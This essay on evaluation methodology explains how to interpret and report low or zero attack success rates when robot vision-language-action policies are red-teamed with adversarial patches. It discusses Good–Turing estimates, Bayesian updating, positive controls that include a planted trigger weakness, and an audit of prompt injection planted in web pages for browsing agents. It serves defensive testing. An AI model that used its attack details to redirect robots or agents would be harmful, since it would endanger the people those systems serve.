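On π0.5, the most robust of the three policies Zhao and colleagues tested, Q-DEG found more failure scenes than the method that optimized only for failure. The second method's lower curve therefore understated how many failures there were to find. They suggest that varied scenes help the search reach unusual configurations that a narrower search misses.

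Even Q-DEG covers only a small part of its grid. At four rollouts per scene, 3,200 rollouts are enough for 800 scenes, which can occupy at most 8% of the grid's 10,000 cells. The grid's two dimensions also capture only about half the variation in the policy's responses. If a policy succeeds in all four rollouts of a scene, its true failure rate there could be as high as 53%.

Their count of failure scenes can also mislead because it leaves out scenes where the policy failed all four times. They excluded those scenes because they wanted successful rollouts for retraining. When they sampled scenes uniformly from the whole permitted range, the count for π0-FAST was zero because the policy kept failing all four times.

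The search method also matters when an evaluator retests a policy after a fix. Retraining OpenVLA-OFT on its successes in the random scenes raised its success rate on new random scenes from 56.3% to 82.3%. On Q-DEG's scenes, its success rate rose only from 47.2% to 50.8%. An evaluator who repeated only the random test would have greatly overestimated the policy's robustness.

An evaluator can check whether a flat curve comes from a stuck search by restarting from different points or switching to another method. The three very different UADA patches for π0.5 suggest that evaluators should restart. Neither approach helps, though, if the damaging changes lie outside the space the search can reach. π0.5 failed 12% of the time on average under the worst lighting that *Eva-VLA* found, but it failed in about a quarter of LIBERO-MOR rollouts when the brightness or shadows changed, although nobody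 had optimised those changes. The set-ups differed, and the doubt about LIBERO-MOR's disturbed runs applies here too. Still, *Eva-VLA* varies a single spotlight and rules out extreme exposure, so a longer search wouldn't have tried the other kinds of lighting.

### Estimating the failures nobody found

When a test finds some failures, they may give a hint about how many it missed. Software testers have a similar problem in fuzzing, where they run a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see what makes it crash. Suppose 10,000 inputs cause 12 different crashes, four of which happen only once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next input will cause a new kind of crash:

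crashes seen exactly once / number of inputs = 4 / 10,000 = 0.04%

If any one of the 10,000 inputs had come last, it would have revealed a new crash only if no other input had caused the same one. This is true of four inputs, so a randomly chosen last input would have had a 4 in 10,000 chance of revealing a new crash. The next input should have about the same chance if it comes from the same source as the others.

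Suppose an evaluator tests the arm on 1,000 randomly drawn scenes, and it misses its grasp in 30, picks up the wrong object in six, knocks over a bottle in one and freezes in one. Two kinds of failure occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next scene produces a new kind is about 2 in 1,000, or 0.2%. The estimate depends on how finely the evaluator sorts the failures. Counting missed grasps of a bowl and of a mug as different kinds would probably leave more kinds that occurred only once, which would raise the estimate.

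When a test finds no failures, the estimated failure rate is zero, however few scenes the evaluator tried. The 3/n rule, where n is the number of scenes, is safer here and gives an upper limit of 0.3% for 1,000 scenes.

A bigger problem is that the method assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, whereas an adaptive search uses earlier results to choose what to try next. Suppose a search finds its first failure on the 100th try and spends the next 400 tries on small variations, all of which fail in the same way. No type of failure has occurred exactly once, so the estimate is zero, but only because the search stopped exploring elsewhere. The search method in Zhao and colleagues' experiment that searched only for failures could easily produce this pattern. Q-DEG could have the opposite bias, since it seeks out unfamiliar cases and so may find many types of failure that each occur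 once.

The evaluator can avoid this bias by setting aside some rollouts for random scenes and applying the estimate only to those. The result would still describe the average case, not the worst case.

### How far a failed attack should move our beliefs

Let's call a policy vulnerable if some permitted patch makes it fail in at least half of rollouts. Let v be the probability, before the test, that the policy is vulnerable, and d the probability that the test would expose the vulnerability if there is one. If the test never reports a vulnerability that doesn't exist, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the policy is vulnerable even though the attack failed:

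v(1 − d) / (v(1 − d) + 1 − v)

With v = 80% and d = 90%, this is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.20), or 29%. With d = 20%, it is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.20), or 76%, so we learn almost nothing from the failed attack.

| Chance that the test would expose a vulnerability | Still vulnerable, starting from 50% | Still vulnerable, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 76% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 90% | 9% | 29% |
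| 99% | 1% | 4% |

A starting value of 80% seems reasonable for a policy that faces a white-box attacker with a visible patch. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 have each failed almost every time under at least one patch of this kind, and Nasr and colleagues broke most of the language-model defences they tested. A lower value would make sense for an attacker with a tiny budget and no access to the policy.

Nobody knows d exactly, but we can still use the calculation to check what someone must assume to claim that a policy is robust. If we start with an 80% chance that the policy is vulnerable, then after one failed attack it is more likely robust than not only if d is above 75%. Anyone who claims robustness on that evidence should be able to explain why the attack would have exposed more than three in four vulnerable policies.

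Trying more attacks gives more evidence of robustness if they fail for different reasons. Suppose an evaluator thinks a policy has an 80% chance of being vulnerable, and runs ten attacks that would each have a 20% chance of exposing the vulnerability if it exists. If those chances are independent, ten failures lower the probability of vulnerability to 30%. If the attacks would all fail for the same reason, so that they either all succeed or all fail, ten failures lower it only to 76%. Ten patch attacks on the vision encoder are probably closer to the second case.

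### What a positive control can tell us

A positive control can help estimate d. The evaluator runs the same attack on policies already known to be vulnerable and counts how often it works. If it works on nine out of ten, d is about 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 55% to almost 100%. If d is 55%, a failed attack on the target would still leave a 64% probability that the target is vulnerable, compared with 29% if d is 90%.

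The controls may also be easier to break than the target. We usually know that a policy is vulnerable because somebody has broken it, often with a similar attack, so the available controls exclude policies on which such attacks tend to fail. EDPA made OpenVLA fail in every rollout, which would make OpenVLA a perfect positive control, but the same attack was less effective than random pixels against π0.5. Researchers also tend to develop attacks on the same well-known policies that they later use as controls.

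A control on the target policy itself, with a larger budget, avoids some of these problems, but it may overstate the attack's power at a small budget. On task 1, Pan and colleagues' two attacks were equally effective with a budget of three brightness levels, so a control at that budget would have given no reason to prefer either. With a budget of one level, the endpoint attack did less than half the damage of the flow-aware attack.

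The evaluator could also plant a weakness by retraining a copy of the target to drop whatever it is holding when a certain pattern appears, then check whether the attack finds that pattern or an equally harmful one. A planted weakness may be easier to find than a natural one, so finding it is only modest evidence that d is high. But if the attack misses it, the evaluator has good reason to distrust the attack's zero success rate on the original policy.

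## How to report a low or zero attack success rate

When nearly all of an evaluator's attacks have failed, a small change in wording can turn a true statement into one that nobody has shown. Here are three claims about the same policy:

1. These attacks failed in these trials.
2. On tasks like these, these attacks succeed less than 1% of the time, with 95% confidence.
3. No attack of this kind can succeed more than 1% of the time.

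If someone then invents a patch that works every time, the claim about every attack is false. Both claims about "these attacks" are still true, because the new patch wasn't one of them.

To say that the attacks failed, the evaluator needs accurate records and a judge that doesn't miss successes. To put an upper bound on the success rate, they also need rollouts sampled from the tasks the claim is about, a number of rollouts chosen in advance, and an allowance for similar rollouts. A claim about every attack requires a certificate that covers the whole rollout, not just single decisions, and no number of failed attacks can replace that certificate.

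Words such as "robust" and "secure" suggest a claim about every attack, even when the evidence is a few dozen failed ones.

### What the report has to contain

| Item | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The result also covers attackers with more access or a bigger patch |
| Success criterion and denominator | An attack that missed its goal had no effect on the robot |
| Raw counts | 0 of 10 is as informative as 0 of 1,000 |
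| Clean and random-patch results | Every failure under attack is the attacker's doing |
| Seeds and starting states | One unlucky patch represents the whole method |
| Interval and its assumptions | Zero in the sample means zero in general |
| Effort spent | A quick search was a thorough one |
| Stopping rule | The evaluator planned the number of rollouts, when in fact they stopped once the result looked good |
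| Positive control | The attack code must have been working |
| Untested cells | An input that the report doesn't mention has passed |
| Policy version | The result applies to the next release |

The evaluator should write down the success criterion before the test. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate while lowering the cup, and then tip it over on the table. Two of the three researchers present called this a failure and the third called it a success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the task's designer write the criterion and somebody else apply it, which makes gaps in the description easier to notice.

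They also provide an example report for two policies that put an energy bar on a tray. It lists the ten starting positions, each used twice per policy, and gives the number of runs on each of two days, four days apart. It also states that the evaluator didn't know which policy was running and that collisions with other items didn't count as failures. The policies succeeded 13 and 14 times out of 20 but failed differently. One mostly failed by fumbling or dropping the bar, while the other picked it up every time but sometimes took it to the wrong place. An attack report should describe failures in the same way. If a patch never achieves the attacker's goal but often makes the gripper miss, reporting those misses shows the next evaluator where to search.

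Chouldechova and colleagues found that a badly defined attack success rate (ASR) often can't be corrected afterwards unless the experimenters kept very detailed logs. They had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing logs weren't enough.

### A complete report on an invented policy

Suppose a company tests version 2.1 of a flow-matching policy that sorts objects into a blue bin. The attacker has the policy's weights and wants the robot to put the objects in a red bin instead. The attacker may keep one fixed patch in view for the whole rollout, covering up to 5% of the main camera's image. The evaluators run the tests in simulation and add the patches digitally. An attack succeeds if the object is in the red bin when the rollout ends, which the simulator checks automatically.

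The test has ten tasks, each with a different object, and 30 starting states per task. The evaluators run every condition from the same 300 starting states, so each attacked rollout has a matching clean one. They use four attack methods and make three patches from different random seeds with each method. Three of the methods use gradients and run for 10,000 steps, by which point their progress has levelled off. The fourth makes 5,000 queries to the policy. The evaluators fixed all these numbers in advance.

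| Condition | Objects in the red bin | Task failures for each patch, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0 of 300 | 18 |
| Three random patches | 0 of 900 | 25, 27, 29 |
| Attack on the final action | 0 of 900 | 29, 30, 33 |
| Attack on the vision encoder | 0 of 900 | 26, 28, 31 |
| Attack on the first refinement step | 0 of 900 | 36, 41, 58 |
| Search using outputs only | 0 of 900 | 25, 27, 30 |
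| Control: refinement-step patch covering 20% of the image | 171 of 300 | 204 |
| Control: no patch, instruction asks for the red bin | 276 of 300 | not applicable |

None of the twelve permitted patches achieved the attacker's goal. The evaluators treat the patch with 58 task failures as the best attack because it disturbed the policy most.

For 0 successes in 300 rollouts, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is 1.0%. Since all twelve patches scored zero, this limit applies to whichever patch is truly the strongest, averaged over these ten tasks. To extend the limit to sorting tasks in general, the evaluators must account for rollouts within a task being similar. They assume a within-task correlation of 0.3, taken from the control with the larger patch, which raises the limit to about 9.2%. With a correlation of 0.1, it would be 3.8%.

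The conclusions could then read:

> In simulation, none of twelve patches covering 5% of the main camera's image made version 2.1 of the policy put an object in the red bin. On these ten tasks, the strongest of the twelve succeeds less than 1.0% of the time, with 95% confidence. For similar tasks, the upper limit is roughly 9%, which depends on an assumed correlation. One of the twelve patches did raise task failures from 18 to 58 in 300 rollouts. A patch covering 20% of the image achieved the attacker's goal in 171 of 300 rollouts. The evaluators did not test printed patches, the wrist camera, altered instructions or other attacker goals. These results put no upper limit on the success rate of any attack other than the twelve patches.

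A press release about the same test might contain any of these overclaims:

- "The policy is robust." One patch more than tripled the number of failed tasks. An accurate version is "twelve patches failed to redirect objects to the red bin, though one raised the task failure rate from 6% to 19%".
- "The policy is secure against patches." The larger patch worked 57% of the time. Even at the permitted size, three failures per method leave open the possibility that up to 63% of the patches a method produces would work in at least half of rollouts. The company can say that "none of twelve patches, made with four named methods and covering 5% of the image, reached the attacker's goal".
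- "The policy is 0% vulnerable." Zero is the rate in the sample. The company can report "0 of 300 for each patch, with an upper limit of 1.0% on these tasks". The best permitted patch might still succeed anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time.

If the company pooled all 3,600 attacked rollouts, the limit would be 0.08%, but it would apply only to the average attack success rate across the twelve patches.

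### Two published zeros

*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0% on a 70-item benchmark for RuleGraph, a safety method for robots that take their plans from a language model. With the language model Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, three competing methods let through two, five and seven attacks. The experimenters then gave RuleGraph 40 safe instructions to check that it wasn't just refusing everything, and it completed all of them.

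That check makes the zero much more informative, but it still needs a confidence interval. If the 70 items are independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate is 4.2%. RuleGraph beats the best competitor by only two attacks, and if the two methods were equally good, both disagreements would favor the same method half the time. Its lead of seven attacks over the weakest competitor is harder to explain by luck, because seven disagreements would all favor the same method only about 1.6% of the time if those two methods were equally good.

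*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) gives a more detailed example from outside robotics. Saban tested AI agents that operate websites for a user by planting hand-written malicious text in the pages. No attack succeeded in 140 episodes of multi-step tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The abstract reports the upper limit on the attack success rate, 2.60%, right next to the zero.

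Saban also reports the raw count, which was 2 successes in 158 episodes. Both successes came from a banking task whose correct answer had changed during the experiment, so Saban excluded that task, leaving 140 episodes. Readers who disagree with the exclusion can put the task back and get an upper limit of about 4.5%.

Because the audit gives totals for each phase of testing, readers can also find smaller problems. The totals appear to add up to 140 only if they include four episodes with no attack. The 140 episodes also combine two models. GPT-5.4 seems to account for 58 of them, which alone would give an upper limit of about 6.2%. Many episodes also share a task, so they probably provide less information than 140 independent episodes would.

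The most unusual part of the audit is its analysis of why the rate was zero. Saban rules out the possibility that the malicious text never reached the models. The test software cuts off its text description of each page after 4,000 characters, but attacks placed at the start of the page also failed. The agents may instead ignore anything unrelated to their task. Saban favours the explanation that hand-written attacks resemble the text that models have learned to reject, and that machine-optimised text would work better.

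To test this, Saban ran an automated attack that adds random strings to the hand-written text. Its success rate was also zero, over 100 episodes. Saban says that this measures the preferred explanation directly, but that is hard to accept because a failed search can't show that a better one would succeed. The search had only five tries for each combination of task and text, and it received a reward only when an attack worked. None did, so it had nothing to learn from and was effectively guessing at random.

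Saban's introduction describes the automated result as a "ceiling", but the detailed discussion calls it "the floor of the RL-attacker family, not the ceiling" (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward). "Floor" is correct because the rate is only a lower bound. The audit lists attackers that the result doesn't cover, including those with gradients or more than five tries. Its documentation says not to cite the benchmark as evidence that such agents are safe in deployment.

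Saban cites 36 successes in 552 episodes with older models and simpler tasks as a positive control. These show that the scoring software can register a success. But nearly all came from messages telling the agent to stop because its task was complete, so they are weak evidence that the attacks with other goals were well designed.

### How a robot developer words its results

Google DeepMind released a family of robot models in July 2026, including the reasoning model Gemini Robotics ER 2. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, calls it the company's safest robotics model to date on benchmarks of following safety constraints and noticing people nearby. Naming the benchmarks makes the claim much easier to check than just calling the model "safe", but "safest to date" only compares it with the company's earlier models. If the previous model had broken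 a safety constraint in 40% of tests and the new one broke it in 30%, the new one would be the safest to date.

Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* similarly claims that the model outperforms its predecessor and other companies' models on these benchmarks. Google says the benchmarks test whether a model respects physical limits and detects humans, so good results don't show what would happen if somebody tried to deceive the model. The announcement gives no attack success rates or numbers of trials, and refers readers to a separate technical report on safety.

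When the company released an earlier model in April 2026, its announcement claimed "superior compliance with Gemini safety policies on adversarial spatial reasoning tasks" compared with previous generations, according to a commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*. This again ranks the models. That sentence alone doesn't show whether the April model failed one adversarial task in 1,000 or one in three, or whether anyone designed the tasks around its weaknesses.

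Google DeepMind's (2026) July model card for the version that runs on the robot itself describes safety evaluations and red-teaming on specific robot bodies, with measures such as collision rates. Knowing that the tests were tied to particular robots is useful because the results may not carry over to a different arm. To use a collision rate as evidence about attacks, a reader would also need to know the number of trials and what the red team could change.

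An earlier card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card*, lists "novel jailbreaking techniques for robotics foundation models" among the risks of misuse. Including this warning near any low ASR is sensible, because the developer can't have tested techniques that don't exist yet.

### Decisions that a bounded result can support

A negative result can still be useful under these rules, even though no test covers all attacks. Failed attacks will rarely settle whether a skilled and patient attacker could ever succeed, but many practical decisions don't depend on knowing that. A developer could fairly complain that an honest report must always list what it hasn't shown, while a competitor who writes "robust" looks better.

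A company can use attack success rates to choose between two versions of a policy, such as 2.1 and 2.2, if it attacks both with the same methods, effort and tasks. It should make new patches for each version. Patches made for the old version may fail on the new one only because they don't match it, as DRIFT's π0 patches did on π0.5.

Old patches are useful for finding regressions, which are weaknesses that an update introduces. Suppose a patch scored 0 of 300 on version 2.1 and scores 6 of 300 on version 2.2 from the same starting states. If the two versions were equally vulnerable, all six changes would go in the same direction only about 3% of the time, so the developers have good reason to investigate. Another zero would be less informative, especially if they had trained version 2.2 on those patches.

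The result also applies to attackers who copy published methods, and many attackers may never try anything more original. Someone who runs the same four methods against version 2.1 with similar computing time will probably fail too, at least in simulation.

A bounded result can also support a limited deployment, if the owner assumes that some untested attack might work every time and plans for that. Suppose the sorting robot handles soft parcels slowly behind a fence, and a separate controller limits its force. The worst outcome is probably parcels in the wrong bin, so the owner could reasonably start a trial. The same 0 of 300 result wouldn't justify letting the robot carry boiling water past customers, because a successful attack could scald someone.

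Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares such safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier alone. The comparison assumes that the holes don't line up. Liu and colleagues warn that one attack may get past both a robot's planner and its safety monitor if they come from the same model family. They also recommend testing in standard simulators, then under realistic sensor conditions, then on a real robot, with low speed, low force and an independent emergency stop for dangerous tests. The company in the example has completed only the simulator stage, so its trial should begin with the real robot under those restrictions.

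### When to test again

A new attack can make an old report a poor guide to what attackers will do, even if it doesn't make the report false. The company should retest version 2.1 when somebody publishes an attack that fits its threat model, particularly one that has broken a related policy. It needs to run only the new attack and the clean, random-patch and positive controls.

A new policy version, a new camera or a change in how the software processes images requires repeating the whole test, including with newly optimised patches. Attack success rates can differ greatly between neighbouring versions. Saban cites tests by the developer Anthropic in which automated browser attacks succeeded in 49.36% of scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but 1.29% with Sonnet 4.6. An update could presumably also make a model much more vulnerable.

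Even an unchanged policy can behave differently when its surroundings change, like the shirt-folding policy that stopped working when somebody reorganised the lab. Repeating a few clean rollouts and the positive control is an easy way to check for this. If either result has shifted noticeably, the old ASR probably no longer applies to the robot.

The company should also keep version 2.1's weights and all twelve patches so that others can rerun the test. Saban had planned to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet for comparison with earlier work, but Anthropic had withdrawn it. In four of the six earlier studies that Saban audited, the tested model was no longer available and the researchers hadn't released their optimised attack text, so nobody else can reproduce the published rates. A company that worries about helping attackers can keep its patches private and still let an outside evaluator rerun the test.
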